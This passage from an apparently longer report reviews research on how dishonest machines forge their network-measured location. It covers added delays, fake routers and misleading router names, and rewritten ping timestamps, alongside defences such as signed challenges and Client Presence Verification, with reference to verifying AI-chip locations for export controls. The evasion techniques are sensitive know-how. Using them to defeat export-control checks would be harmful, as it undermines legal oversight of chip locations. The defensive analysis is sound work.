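| Attacker assumes the speed of light in fibre, moves under 1,000 km | 74% |
| Attacker knows the calibration, all moves | 17% |

Accurate delays are longer than guessed ones, so they make the region larger and the attack easier to detect. An attacker therefore has to choose between precision and stealth. The verifier also faces a tradeoff, because keeping the calibration secret would raise the attacker's median forging error from 671 km to 1,143 km but would also double the share of attacks that pass. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of adding delay may be more accurate than theirs, but argue that these would also be easier to detect. They did not test this, so the figures cover only one strategy, and an attacker might do better with another.

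The paper reports how often attacks passed the detector and how often they put the target in the wrong country, but not how often they did both. Multiplying the two rates would not give the combined rate, because attacks that move the target's apparent location farther are more likely to be detected.

The detector also rejects honest targets that have large regions. When Abdou and colleagues tried a limit of 2,000,000 square kilometres against a stronger attacker, it rejected 8% of honest targets and accepted 71% of attacks. The 2026 measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that false rejections could be far more common with sparse landmarks. Half of the scanners that had contacted 10 to 19 landmarks had regions larger than about 3.4 million square kilometres, so the 2010 limit would have rejected most scanners in that group.

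### Short moves near a border

The detector does worst on moves under 1,000 km, which barely changed the distribution of region sizes in the test. A short move needs little extra delay, because moving the apparent position by 300 km changes the distance to any landmark by at most 300 km, or 3 ms of round-trip time at the speed of light in fibre. Traffic from a target that adds no delay is often delayed by more than that, as on the detour from Moscow to New York.

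The size of the region also limits the error in the estimated position. The region contains both its own centre and the target's true position, as long as no landmark's estimated distance to the target is too short. A round region of 1,000,000 square kilometres has a radius of about 560 km, so a target can appear up to about 560 km from its true position and still pass. The error can be larger if the region is long and narrow.

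An error of 560 km matters a great deal for export controls in Asia, though it may not matter much to a streaming company that wants to keep European viewers out of an American catalogue. Fuzhou in China is about 250 km from Taipei, and Nanning is about 330 km from Hanoi. Someone would need to fake only a short move to make a chip in either city appear to be in Taiwan or Vietnam, and most attempted moves of under 1,000 km went undetected.

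A verifier could lower the limit, but to rule out a shift of 250 km it would have to reject regions larger than about 200,000 square kilometres, assuming they are round. In the data from Ye and colleagues, only 39% of the scanners that had contacted 20 or more landmarks had regions that small. The other 61% would have failed the check even though their operators had no reason to mislead anyone about their position.

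A verifier that wants to know whether a chip is outside China can avoid much of this problem by ignoring the region's centre and checking whether any part of the region is in China. As in the first three-landmark example, added delay can then turn "outside" into "unknown" but cannot produce a false "outside", provided the disks are sound. The detector measures the region's size, but the verifier needs to know which countries the region covers.

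### Landmarks inside the permitted region

Because of this geometry, Gill and colleagues recommend that a verifier put its landmarks inside the region it wants to keep impostors out of. If all the landmarks are in North America, a target in Europe would have to seem closer to every landmark to appear to be in North America, and it cannot shorten any RTT. Gill and colleagues deduced this but did not test it, because all the targets in this part of their study were in North America.

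Their argument shows that the target cannot imitate a machine in North America, but the centre of the feasible region could still fall there, because a target can also distort the region by delaying its replies to every landmark. Suppose the target is 3,000 km east of the middle of the triangle in the example and delays its replies until all three landmarks measure 35 ms. Each distance bound is then 3,500 km. The three disks overlap in an almost circular region centred near the middle of the triangle, so the method returns a point among the landmarks.

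This region covers about 30 million square kilometres, three times the area of Canada, and still contains the target. The detector would reject it, as would a verifier that required the whole region to be inside the permitted area. Well-placed landmarks therefore protect a verifier only if it checks the region as well as the estimate.

Landmarks close to the permitted sites make the test stricter. A reply within 2 ms to a landmark in Taipei, for instance, would exclude Fuzhou. The landmark has to be close to the honest chip, so the verifier must decide in advance where it expects chips to be. Avellar and Grunewald propose a network of trusted landmarks in or near the main data-centre hubs. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS estimates that this would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to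 $12.5 million a year.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, give an example of how landmark distance matters. They measured RTTs from 30 established landmarks to a rented GPU that its provider said was in Sofia. The smallest disk had a radius of 3,168 km, and the resulting region included Reykjavik. In a test of a rented Nvidia B200 with 168 usable volunteer-hosted devices as landmarks, the RTT from the nearest device was 0.79 ms, which gave a radius of 79 km. They conclude that enforcement needs honest landmarks nearby, because without them the host can enlarge the disks at will or stop responding.

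## The 2010 test of forged routes and router names

Gill and colleagues modelled the adversary as a cloud provider that controls several internet addresses and connects to the rest of the internet in more than one city. It can delay replies, influence the route by which outside traffic reaches the target, and present routers that do not exist.

Fake routers affect only topology-aware geolocation, which uses the routers along a landmark's path to the target as reference points. The routers' replies are unsigned, so the landmark cannot verify that a router inside the target's network is real.

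The paper's four claims about topology-aware geolocation all depend on how many gateways the adversary has. A gateway is a router through which outside traffic enters the adversary's network.

### Added delay behind one gateway

If every path to the target passes through a single gateway, the verifier can detect selective delays and remove most of their effect. For example, a target 1 ms from its gateway might add 8 ms to its replies to landmark B and 3 ms to its replies to landmark C.

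| Landmark | RTT to gateway | RTT to target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 ms | 6 ms | 1 ms |
| B | 9 ms | 18 ms | 9 ms |
| C | 12 ms | 16 ms | 4 ms |

All three messages cover the same last stretch, so the differences should be nearly equal, and the verifier can see that they are not. It can also remove the effect of the added delay by keeping the smallest difference, just as it keeps the smallest of several RTTs, and conclude that the target is within 100 km of the gateway.

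The target could avoid the inconsistency by delaying every reply equally. If it added 3 ms to all of them, the smallest difference would be 4 ms and the disk around the gateway would grow to 400 km, but its centre would not move.

This argument holds only if the gateway replies honestly. If the adversary runs the gateway and delays its replies by the same amounts as the target's, the last column shows 1 ms for every landmark. The verifier then has to use the last router outside the adversary's network instead. The argument does hold for a home user, whose internet provider runs the gateway, and there tracing the route makes a location harder to fake. Gill and colleagues still conclude that topology-aware methods fare no better than delay-based ones against an attacker that only adds delay. That conclusion is more negative than their argument supports, and they did not test the single-gateway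 case.

### Added delay behind several gateways

An adversary with several gateways can add a different delay behind each one. Replies through the same gateway are then consistent with each other, so the verifier sees nothing odd. However, the adversary still cannot shorten any delay. The gateways take the place of the landmarks, so the attack can be no more effective than adding delay against constraint-based geolocation with fewer landmarks.

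Gill and colleagues therefore carried over their earlier results without a new experiment. The smaller number of reference points could matter, though. If a provider has four gateways, the verifier has four useful positions instead of 49, and Gueye and colleagues had found that mean error kept falling as the number of landmarks rose to about 30.

### What fake routers add

Fake routers cannot move the estimate if the adversary has only one gateway, because all the delays inside the network then start from the same point. Those delays affect how far the target seems to be from the gateway but not in which direction. The paper claims that an adversary with three or more gateways in different places can in theory make the target appear anywhere.

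In the three-landmark example, suppose the adversary has a gateway next to each of A, B and C, and again wants the target at (350, 150) to appear at (600, 150). Added delay alone left the estimate 160 km from the forged location, because a target 474 km from B cannot answer as quickly as a machine 250 km from B. A router that does not exist has no true position, so no physical limit stops it from appearing to be 250 km from B. The adversary can present one whose delays correspond to 618 km from A, 250 km from B and 585 km from C. The three disks then meet only at the forged location.

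The target appears to be connected to this fake router. Its RTT from B still cannot be less than 4.7 ms, and the path to the fake router accounts for only 2.5 ms of that, so the other 2.2 ms has to appear somewhere on the route. If it appears on the last link, the verifier draws a disk with a radius of about 224 km around the fake router, which does not reach the target's true location 250 km away. A target that only adds delay cannot exclude its true position from a feasible region that already contained it, but a target that forges routes can.

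The adversary can make the target appear anywhere only if it knows where the verifier will place the gateways and how the verifier converts delay into distance, although Gill and colleagues expect that a determined provider could work this out. The gateways also need to surround the forged location, so a provider with gateways only in Europe would find it hard to make a target appear in a particular Brazilian city.

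### Design of the test

The simulated network had gateways at four PlanetLab machines, in Victoria (British Columbia), Riverside (California), Ithaca (New York) and Gainesville (Florida). The gateways surround most of the contiguous United States. The network also had 14 fake routers behind the gateways. Eleven were near the forged locations, each linked to its three nearest neighbours, and the other three were spread around the country.

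The targets were the 50 North American machines from the earlier test and 30 European ones. Gill and colleagues tried to make all 80 appear at each of 11 places in the United States, which gave 880 attempts, 330 of them with European targets. The other American machines served as landmarks. Each landmark's route followed a real path to the nearest gateway, and the simulator then added the shortest fake path to the forged location.

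The simulator never let the delay beyond the gateway fall below the time light in fibre would need to reach the target's true location. If the fake path was too short to account for that delay, the simulator spread the extra delay over the fake links. The test was therefore stricter on the adversary than the theoretical claim, which lets the adversary choose any delay.

The researchers attacked a generic topology-aware method rather than Octant, so the results do not show how much Octant's weighting of constraints would have helped.

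### Results with forged routes

| | Forged routes | Forged routes and router names |
|---|---|---|
| Median forging error, target in North America | 680 km | about 50 km |
| Median forging error, target in Europe | 929 km | about 50 km |
| Median feasible region, honest targets | 102,273 km² | 4,448 km² |
| Median feasible region under attack | 50,441 km² | 790 km² |

The adversary with fake routers achieved the 680 km error by calculating its delays from the speed of light in fibre. An attacker that added delay on the same assumption had a median error of 1,143 km, but achieved 671 km when it knew the calibration. Forged routes therefore made an adversary without the calibration about as accurate as a delay-adding attacker that had it. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different sets of forged locations.

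The error from forging also grew slowly with distance, while the median error from added delay grew by 0.4 to 0.7 km for each kilometre of attempted move. Forged routes are therefore much more useful than added delay over long distances.

The results for European targets are the most serious for a verifier because every attempt put the target in the United States, even though the median error was 37% higher than for North American targets. (The paper reports a 50% rise, which its own figures do not support.) Landmarks inside the permitted region were supposed to prevent this, but the landmarks in this test were in the United States and did not help.

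A target in London might claim to be in Chicago and receive its traffic through Ithaca. Light in fibre takes about 56 ms to make the round trip between Ithaca and London but only about 9 ms between Ithaca and Chicago. The adversary has to explain the other 47 ms, which it can present as slow links inside an American network. A verifier that used only the total RTT would draw disks with radii of at least 5,600 km, all of which would include London, so it could not conclude that the target was in the United States. The physical limit still holds, but the topology-aware method replaces it with tighter limits based on routers that the adversary invented.

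The extra delay even helped some European targets forge their locations more accurately. Links that run at the full speed of light in fibre are unusually fast compared with the calibration, and adding delay brought them closer to the speeds expected of real links.

### Misleading router names

Topology-aware methods use a tool called undns to infer routers' locations from the city and airport codes in their names. The network's operator chooses these names, so an adversary who runs the network can give the last router before the target a name that points to the forged location. The method then places the target there too, unless other constraints contradict it.

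Forged router names work even if the adversary has only one gateway, because a city name gives a position directly, while delays from a single gateway carry no information about direction. In the simulation, names reduced the median forging error by 93%, to about 50 km. The error varied by less than 60 km between moves of 500 km and 4,000 km and was about the same for North American and European targets.

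*Towards IP geolocation using delay and topology measurements* (Katz-Bassett, John and colleagues, 2006) checked router names against delays. This catches a name that would put a router further away than its RTT allows, but it is much weaker against an adversary, who can lengthen the RTT until the name becomes plausible.

Misleading names also occur by accident. Octant identified routers that were several hundred miles from the American state their names suggested, because the operator had named them after the router at the other end of a connection. Wong and colleagues relied on Octant's weights to let other constraints outweigh such errors. A constraint's weight falls exponentially as the delay between the reference point and the target rises, because nearby measurements are usually more accurate. This weighting could help an attacker, since a fake router that seems to be 1 ms from the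 target would count for more than a real landmark 60 ms away.

### Why region size gives no warning

Added delay always enlarges the feasible region, so a limit on region size caught most of the attacks in the earlier test. Forged routes instead shrank the median region, by about half without router names and by more than four fifths with them. The forged regions were probably smaller because the fake networks had several short links converging on each forged location and none of the detours that make real measurements less precise.

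No limit on region size would separate honest results from forged ones well here. A limit of 60,000 square kilometres would reject at least half of the honest results obtained without router names and accept at least half of the forged ones. The previous section's limit of 1,000,000 square kilometres is almost ten times the honest median, and a typical forged region would pass easily.

Checking which countries the region covers does not help either. That check works against added delay only because the region still contains the true position. With router names, the median region under attack was equivalent to a disk with a radius of about 16 km, so a target in Europe could receive a region entirely within one American city. Here a small region, normally a sign of a reliable estimate, shows only that the adversary's fake measurements agree with each other.

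### Circuitousness as a warning

Gill and colleagues proposed a different signal, the circuitousness of each path. To calculate it, the verifier adds the distances from the landmark to the first router, between successive routers, and from the last router to the target's estimated position. It then divides the total by the direct distance from the landmark to that position. A perfectly direct path has a ratio of 1.

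Forged routes tend to have higher ratios because traffic must enter the adversary's network through one of a few gateways before it can appear to go to the forged location, and the ratios did rise in the simulation. The verifier could discard landmarks with unusually high ratios or, in a system such as Octant, give them less weight. However, the paper reports no detection rate for either rule and no threshold for calling a path suspicious.

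Honest paths would make that threshold hard to choose, because a forged path can look more direct than an honest one. In the earlier example, the message from Berlin to Prague through Frankfurt travels about 830 km to cover 280 km, a ratio of 3.0. If the target claims to be in Chicago and a landmark in Denver reaches it through the gateway in Riverside, the path covers about 4,000 km, compared with a direct distance of about 1,480 km. Its ratio is 2.7 if the fake part is straight. A path from New York through Ithaca to Chicago would have a ratio of only about 1.05.

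Local traffic can take far less direct routes. Wong and colleagues describe messages between home users in Ithaca and Cornell University that passed through Syracuse, Brockport and New York City. They travelled about 800 miles between points less than a mile apart, a ratio of more than 800. The ratio is least informative when the landmark is close to the target, which is also when delay measurements are most useful.

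Gill and colleagues note that a clever adversary could also lower the ratio by designing its network with more direct paths, and that more gateways would make this easier. The calculation relies on the estimated positions of the routers, including the fake ones, so the adversary supplies some of the data used to detect it.

### Inputs that the target controls

The paper, co-written by Octant's lead author, Bernard Wong, describes the greater vulnerability of the more accurate methods as its most surprising finding. Router names shrank the median region for honest targets by a factor of 23, but they also cut the adversary's median forging error by a factor of about 14. The verifier gained precision by trusting the names, which also let the adversary use them to choose a false location.

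Extra information is a risk when the target can influence it. Octant can exclude oceans, deserts and other uninhabited areas from a region, and a target cannot change that geography. The adversary in this model also cannot affect calibration between landmarks. However, Octant can use postcodes from the public address registries, which are supplied by the organisation that holds the addresses. Before adding an input, a verifier would need to ask who can change it, as well as how much it improves accuracy for honest targets.

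Wang and colleagues relied on published street addresses in *Towards Street-Level Client-Independent IP Geolocation*. Gill and colleagues did not test this kind of input, but an adversary that ran a web server beside the target and published a false address for the server might be able to move the target's estimated position, as a false router name does.

Abdou and colleagues took the 2010 results to mean that delay-based methods were more resilient, and in 2017 they tested only those methods. The figures for forged routes have therefore been examined less thoroughly than those for added delay. The forged-route figures come from one simulated network with four gateways, far fewer than a large cloud provider would have.

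## The 2017 test of targets that can also shorten measured delay

Gill and colleagues assumed that a target could lengthen an RTT but not shorten it. In 2017 Abdou and colleagues showed that this assumption fails for the tools that geolocation researchers commonly use to measure delay. Their attack makes the landmark record a shorter time than the message took, without making any signal travel faster.

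If a target can take 10 ms off a measured RTT, the distance bound computed from it shrinks by 1,000 km, and the feasible region may no longer contain the target. Checking which countries the region covers then gives no protection.

### How a landmark can record too short a time

Most published methods measure delay with ping, a standard program that sends a short message and times the echo, or with traceroute, which does the same for each router along a path. Engineers use these programs to diagnose faults, when the machine at the other end has no reason to interfere. An RTT measurement uses only the landmark's clock, read once when the message leaves and again when the reply arrives. A dishonest target can falsify either reading.

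Many versions of ping, including the usual ones on Linux and Mac computers at the time of the tests, don't record when they send a message. Instead, they write the time into the message and read it back from the reply, relying on the target to return it unchanged. If the target alters the time before replying, the landmark calculates whatever RTT the target chooses.

Other tools keep the departure time in the landmark's memory, where the target cannot reach it. However, they recognise replies by labels that follow a simple pattern, so a target can predict the next label and send its reply before the message arrives. The landmark then measures a delay shorter than the real round trip.

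To demonstrate the problem, Abdou and colleagues put a machine online that answered five pings normally, then made the apparent RTT another 2 ms shorter with each of the next 25. The last apparent RTT was 50 ms too short, which would reduce a distance bound by 5,000 km.

In the three-landmark example, the target that could only add delay had an estimated position 160 km from the forged location, because landmark B's disk could not shrink. Suppose the target can also shorten its measured delay, reducing B's radius from 550 km to 326 km, while the radii for A and C grow to 638 km and 633 km as before. The three disks then overlap in a patch with corners at about (588, 248), (482, 72) and (628, 110). Its centre is about 35 km from the forged location. The patch covers about 14,000 square kilometres, compared with 10,600 for the honest target and 87,000 for the target that only added delay. The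 target's true position is 474 km from B, so it lies well outside the patch.

### Design of the test

The researchers used 144 PlanetLab machines around the world, 122 as landmarks and 51 as targets, with some in both roles. They tried to make each target appear to be at 50 places, the geographical centres of 20 countries and 30 American states, for a total of 2,550 attempts. In half of the attempts, the false location was at least 7,600 km from the real one.

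iPlane, a project that measured paths across the internet, collected the delays on 27 March 2014. As in 2010, the researchers altered real delays in a calculation rather than attacking live landmarks. They assumed that a target could change each RTT by exactly the intended amount. This is realistic for a target that rewrites the time in a reply, but a target that replies early would be less exact because it has to guess when the next message will arrive.

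The test covered constraint-based geolocation, GeoPing (which compares patterns of delay), and the segmented polynomial method that Dong and colleagues published in 2012. The segmented polynomial method sorts a landmark's calibration measurements into groups and fits a separate curve to each, because the relation between delay and distance changes as distances grow.

All the adversaries knew where the landmarks were, but each controlled only its own machine. They could not influence the calibration or see its results, so in this respect they were weaker than the stronger of the two 2010 attackers.

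| Adversary | Can lengthen RTTs | Can shorten RTTs | Signal speed it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | One third of the speed of light |
| B | Yes | No | Two thirds of the speed of light, as in fibre |
| C | Yes | No | One third of the speed of light |
| D | Yes | Yes | A separate speed for each landmark, calculated from its own RTTs |

Adversary B uses the 2010 strategy of an attacker without the calibration. The figure of one third comes from Katz-Bassett and colleagues, who found that messages on real internet routes usually advance at two ninths to four ninths of the speed of light. To seem 1,000 km further from a landmark, B adds 10 ms to its reply and C adds 20 ms. C differs from B only in the speed it assumes, and from A only in being unable to shorten RTTs, so the test can separate the effect of the assumed speed from the effect of shortening RTTs.

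Adversary D also knows the true RTT between itself and each landmark. It uses this to calculate how fast messages travel to that landmark, and assumes that messages from the forged location would travel at the same speed. D therefore allows for a landmark's slow connection, as the landmark's own calibration does.

### Forging errors

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint-based | 1,100 km | 6,300 km | 3,800 km | 700 km |
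| GeoPing | 1,800 km | 6,700 km | 3,100 km | 1,630 km |
| Segmented polynomial | 2,250 km | 5,350 km | 3,600 km | 2,200 km |

These are median forging errors. Against constraint-based geolocation, a third of A's attempts ended within 700 km of the forged location and two thirds within 1,700 km. The paper's abstract highlights adversaries that moved more than 15,000 km or came within 100 km of the forged location. One attempt did both, moving 15,092 km with an error of 71 km, but only about 2% of A's attempts had errors below 100 km.

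Part of every error comes from the geolocation method itself, which would also have somewhat misplaced an honest machine at the forged location. Abdou and colleagues suggest this as one reason A did better against constraint-based geolocation than against GeoPing.

Switching from B's assumed speed for internet traffic to C's reduced the median error against constraint-based geolocation by 2,500 km. Adding the ability to shorten RTTs, which turns C into A, reduced it by another 2,700 km. About half of the improvement over the 2010 strategy therefore came from the paper's main discovery, that targets can shorten RTTs, and the other half came from a better guess about traffic speed.

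That guess weakens the case for keeping the calibration secret. In 2010, knowing the calibration reduced the attacker's median error by 41%, but C did 40% better than B without it. The two tests used different machines and distances, so the similar figures are partly a coincidence. Still, an attacker can apparently get much of the benefit of knowing the calibration by assuming a realistic speed.

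D's advantage over A was large against constraint-based geolocation (36%) but small against GeoPing (9%) and the segmented polynomial method (2%). Abdou and colleagues describe A as slightly better than D against GeoPing, which contradicts their medians, although A may have done better elsewhere in the distribution. They recommend that landmarks block outsiders from measuring the delay to them, which would turn D into A. This would be hard to enforce completely, because D could measure the delay to a machine near the landmark instead.

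### Why the 2010 strategy looks so much worse

B's median error was 5.5 times the 1,143 km that Gill and colleagues reported for the same strategy, mainly because the median attempted move was also 5.5 times as long (7,600 km against 1,379 km). In both tests, the strategy therefore did about 17% better than doing nothing.

B's forging error grows with the length of the attempted move because B cannot seem closer to the landmarks around a distant forged location. The correlation between move length and error was 0.89 for B, but only 0.54 for A and 0.33 for D, which could both shorten delays.

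This also means that A's median error of 1,100 km should not be compared directly with the 2010 figure of 1,143 km, because A's error came from moves several times longer. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot made a fairer comparison in *On the Evasion of Delay-Based IP Geolocation*, an earlier technical report from 2014 on the same experiment. They divided the attempts by distance and read the 2010 results off the published graphs.

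| Attempted move | Adversary A | 2010 attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 km | 80% of errors below 900 km | 80% of errors below 2,266 km |
| 5,000 to 11,000 km | 75% of errors below 2,000 km | 75% of errors above 6,120 km |

The two studies used different landmarks, so the comparison is still approximate. It is especially rough for long moves because Gill and colleagues had landmarks only in North America.

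### Whether a target can choose its country

Abdou and colleagues conclude that their adversaries could mostly control the country in which they appeared. They inferred this from the size of the errors and did not report how many attempts ended in the intended country. The conclusion depends heavily on the country, because an error of 1,100 km is small compared with the width of the United States but nearly three times the length of Taiwan.

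Their main example is a European customer who wants to appear in the United States. From the western edge of Europe, the contiguous United States spans an angle of about 49 degrees. Abdou and colleagues expect about 88% of such customers to succeed, because 88% of A's attempts against constraint-based geolocation missed the intended direction by less than 50 degrees. However, a target that aims at the middle of the country has only about 25 degrees of room on each side. Abdou's doctoral thesis, *Internet Location Verification* (2018), suggests aiming at Florida so that an error moves the result towards Washington State, or aiming at Washington State so that an error moves it towards Florida, and switching if the first attempt fails. This works only if the error is in the right direction or the verifier allows repeated attempts.

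The 88% figure is therefore probably too high for a single attempt. Attempts would still often have succeeded, since A's median direction error was only 9.5 degrees.

### The region-size detector, tested again

The 2010 proposal to reject very large regions relied on the fact that added delay can only enlarge disks. An adversary that can also shorten RTTs can enlarge some disks and shrink others, as in the three-landmark example.

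When Abdou and colleagues applied an area limit of 2,000,000 square kilometres, about the size of Mexico, to constraint-based geolocation, 71% of adversary A's forgeries passed, as did 42% of those by adversary B, which could only add delay. The limit also rejected 8% of honest targets, but that was only four of 51 machines, so the rate for other honest machines could easily be quite different.

Changing the limit helps little. According to the 2014 technical report, a limit of 3,500,000 square kilometres would have rejected no honest targets and accepted 75% of A's forgeries. In the same report, 57% of A's regions were smaller than 250,000 square kilometres, so a limit fourteen times stricter would still have accepted 57% of the forgeries.

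The 2017 paper's summary table gives A's median region as 2 million square kilometres, which conflicts with these results. If 71% of the regions were smaller than that, the median must be lower. The thesis repeats the table, but according to its text, half of D's regions were below 100,000 square kilometres and half of A's were below 200,000. A's median was therefore about 200,000 square kilometres, and the table's figure is probably ten times too large. Based on the table, the 2010 limit of 1,000,000 square kilometres would catch more than half of A's forgeries, but the other figures imply that it would catch between 29% and 43%.

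The detector is even less useful with the other two methods. GeoPing produces no region to measure. With the segmented polynomial method, the median region was below 1 million square kilometres for all four adversaries, including those that only added delay, and Abdou and colleagues found the forged regions almost indistinguishable from honest ones.

There are other possible warning signs besides region size, because A relies on a guess about speed and can subtract too much. If a target is 10,000 km from a landmark, has a true RTT of 170 ms and wants to appear 100 km away, A subtracts 198 ms and the landmark calculates a negative RTT. Smaller errors would leave RTTs too short for the signal to have reached the forged location, or disks that do not overlap. A verifier could reject all of these, but Abdou and colleagues do not say how often such cases arose or how they handled them.

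### Protecting the measurement

Abdou and colleagues attribute the weakness to using ping for a security task, not to ping itself, so their first recommendation is to measure delay another way. A target can make this difficult by ignoring other kinds of messages, but a verifier can treat a refusal to answer as a failed check.

If landmarks do use ping, they need to protect both clock readings. A landmark can easily protect the departure time by storing it in its own memory. If storing a time for every message is inconvenient, it can send the time with a code that only someone with its secret key can compute. A changed time would not match the code.

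To protect the arrival time, the landmark has to prevent early replies. Sending messages at irregular intervals makes them harder to anticipate, but Abdou and colleagues note that a target can still use the average interval to forge replies, though less precisely. Their stronger proposal is to put a random number in every message and accept only replies that contain it, so the target has to receive the message before it can send a valid reply.

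These changes affect only the landmarks. The researchers still expected little support for building them into standard network tools, because most people who use ping do not need them. A verifier that writes its own measuring software does not need that support.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* is a recent example of why the warning matters. Alpay and Alpay use ping times to draw disks around their landmarks, and argue that any error makes the disks too large, because routers give ping messages low priority and may send them by indirect paths. This accounts for distortion by the network, but a dishonest machine could also shorten the measured delay unless the landmark can detect altered or early replies. The scheme uses a cryptographic commitment to make later changes to the recorded times detectable, but this does not show that the times were accurate when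 recorded.

O'Gara and colleagues also consider replies that seem too fast more worrying than slow ones, and suggest that taking many measurements from many landmarks would make it hard to fake one location consistently. The 2017 test gives little support to that defence when replies are unprotected, because its adversaries could adjust the delay to each of 122 landmarks separately.

### What changes when replies are unpredictable

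A signed fresh challenge includes the protection that Abdou and colleagues recommend if the landmark keeps its own record of when it sent the challenge. The results for A and D then no longer apply, including the median errors of 1,100 km and 700 km, the forgeries within 100 km, and the finding that 71% of A's attempts passed the region-size limit. Extra landmarks become useful again, because each one sets a limit that the target can loosen but not tighten.

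The results for B and C still hold, because random numbers cannot stop a target from delaying its answer. C is the stronger of the two, with a median error of 3,800 km against constraint-based geolocation, but it is also easier to detect because its median region was 17.3 million square kilometres, about the area of Russia. B's median error was 6,300 km, but 42% of its attempts passed the limit of 2 million square kilometres. Many of those probably moved the estimate very little, so passing the limit does not mean that the forgery worked.

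Neither figure is an upper limit on what added delay can achieve. Abdou and colleagues left out the 2010 attacker that knows the calibration, because they thought the calibration would be difficult to obtain in practice. They also measured success by how close the estimate came to one chosen point. A target that only wants to avoid appearing in a particular country has an easier task, and they did not measure how often added delay would be enough to do this.

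Protecting the replies does not fix the conversion from delay to distance either. The segmented polynomial method's regions stayed small when the adversaries added delay. A small region from such a method is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the replies, even if every reply carries a valid signature.

The verifier also can't tell who answered from a random number alone, so it still needs the signature to rule out a proxy. Abdou and colleagues excluded proxies from this test, and designed *CPV*, a separate method for checking a claimed location, with proxies in mind.

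## Client Presence Verification and other methods built for lying targets

The attacks in the 2010 and 2017 tests worked by moving a location estimate. A verifier does not need an estimate if the target first claims a position and the landmarks only check that claim. If the claimed place is inside a triangle of landmarks, a target outside the triangle cannot answer all three quickly enough, as the geometry of the 2010 attacks showed. The method only accepts or rejects the claim, so its quality depends on the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, not on location error. A rejection does not show where the target is, and the verifier needs landmarks around every place a target might claim.

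Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot introduced a method of this kind, Client Presence Verification (CPV), in *Location Verification on the Internet* in October 2014 and extended it in a later journal paper. CPV was meant for streaming, gambling and voting websites, so the target (the client) is a visitor's web browser.

### Inferring one-way delays

CPV estimates the smaller of the two one-way delays between the client and each landmark, without trusting the client's clock. Abdou and colleagues measured 80 pairs of landmarks and found that the smaller delay was less than three quarters of the larger in 55% of them.

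The three landmarks, A, B and C, synchronise their clocks with each other. Each in turn sends the client a signed timestamp, which the client must forward to all three. When B receives A's timestamp, it subtracts the time written in it from the time of arrival. The result is the delay from A to the client plus the delay from the client to B. The landmarks also obtain the sum for the opposite trip, from B through the client to A, and keep the smaller of the two, *m*(AB). They do the same for the other two pairs. They then solve three equations for the client's delays *a*, *b* and *c* to the three landmarks:

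*a* + *b* = *m*(AB), *b* + *c* = *m*(BC), *c* + *a* = *m*(CA).

The first delay, for example, is *a* = (*m*(AB) + *m*(CA) − *m*(BC)) / 2.

Suppose the delay is 2.4 ms each way between the client and A, and 3.0 ms each way between the client and B. A message takes 3.4 ms from C to the client but 6.4 ms back because of congestion. The smaller sums are 5.4 ms for A and B, 6.4 ms for B and C, and 5.8 ms for A and C. Solving the equations gives 2.4, 3.0 and 3.4 ms for A, B and C. Halving the RTT would have given 4.9 ms for C.

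The equations can also spread an error from one path to another. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2015), in *Accurate One-Way Delay Estimation with Reduced Client-Trustworthiness*, calculated the expected errors of the equations and of halving the RTT for six assumed sets of delays. When all six one-way delays averaged 30 ms, the equations came within 1.5 ms of the smaller delay 54% of the time, compared with 35% for halving. Halving was better when the path to the landmark being measured was symmetric but the paths to the other two were not. CPV falls back on halved RTTs when the equations give delays that cannot form triangles.

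### The triangle test

CPV treats each delay as a length, with 1 ms counting as 1 km. It only compares these lengths with each other and doesn't treat them as real distances, which makes it less sensitive to congestion that slows a whole region.

The client and the three landmarks form four triangles: a large one between the landmarks, and three smaller ones that each join the client to two landmarks. The area of a triangle with sides *p*, *q* and *r* is

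*T*(*p*, *q*, *r*) = √(*s*(*s* − *p*)(*s* − *q*)(*s* − *r*)), where *s* = (*p* + *q* + *r*) / 2.

If AB, BC and CA are the delays between the landmarks, the test calculates

δ = *T*(*a*, *b*, AB) + *T*(*b*, *c*, BC) + *T*(*c*, *a*, CA) − *T*(AB, BC, CA).

The client's location forms three smaller triangles with the corners of the large one. Their areas add up to the area of the large triangle when the client is inside it, making δ zero, and to more than that when the client is outside, making δ positive.

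The landmarks in the earlier three-landmark example are almost equally far apart. Suppose the one-way delay between each pair is 5.0 ms and the client's messages travel at the same speed as the landmarks'. An honest client is at the client's original position inside the triangle, and a dishonest one is 100 km south of the midpoint between A and B.

| | Client inside | Client 100 km outside |
|---|---|---|
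| Delays to A, B and C | 2.4, 3.0 and 3.4 ms | 2.6, 2.6 and 5.0 ms |
| Sum of the three smaller areas | 11.1 km² | 14.3 km² |
| Area of the large triangle | 10.8 km² | 10.8 km² |
| δ | 0.3 km² | 3.5 km² |

Rounding causes the honest client's 0.3 km² discrepancy, and real networks cause larger ones. CPV therefore accepts any δ up to a tolerance, ε. In this example, any tolerance between 0.3 and 3.5 km² separates the two clients.

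CPV also fails a round if the client's delay to any landmark is too long compared with that landmark's delays to the other two. Without this check, a very distant client could pass because some of the smaller triangles would become long and thin, reducing their area and bringing δ back within the tolerance. A round also fails if both ways of estimating the delays give impossible triangles. After many rounds, CPV accepts the claim if the share passed reaches a threshold, τ. The verifier chooses ε and τ for each triangle by testing machines with known positions.

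### Why added delay does not help

The landmarks sign the timestamps, so a dishonest client cannot forge them. The client can therefore raise the sums of delays but not lower them, as when it must answer a fresh challenge.

The client outside the triangle has sums of 5.2 ms through A and B, 7.6 ms through B and C, and 7.6 ms through C and A. To imitate the client inside, it would need sums of 5.4, 6.4 and 5.8 ms. It can raise the first sum by waiting, but waiting can't lower the other two. Abdou and colleagues prove that moving from any point outside a triangle to any point inside it lowers at least one of the three sums.

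Late forwarding can still make a single estimate too small. In the paper's example, sums of 7, 8 and 9 ms give delays of 3, 4 and 5 ms. If the client raises the last sum to 13 ms, the delays become 1, 6 and 7 ms. The client then seems closer to one landmark but further from the other two.

The proof applies to points on a flat map, but the test uses internet delays. If the outside client in the example had an unusually direct path to C, at the full speed of light in fibre, its delay to C would be 4.0 ms instead of 5.0 ms. δ would fall from 3.5 to 1.3 km², and a tolerance set generously for honest clients might let this client pass. CPV therefore assumes that a dishonest client's connections are not much faster, for their length, than those between the landmarks.

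### What the evaluation of CPV found

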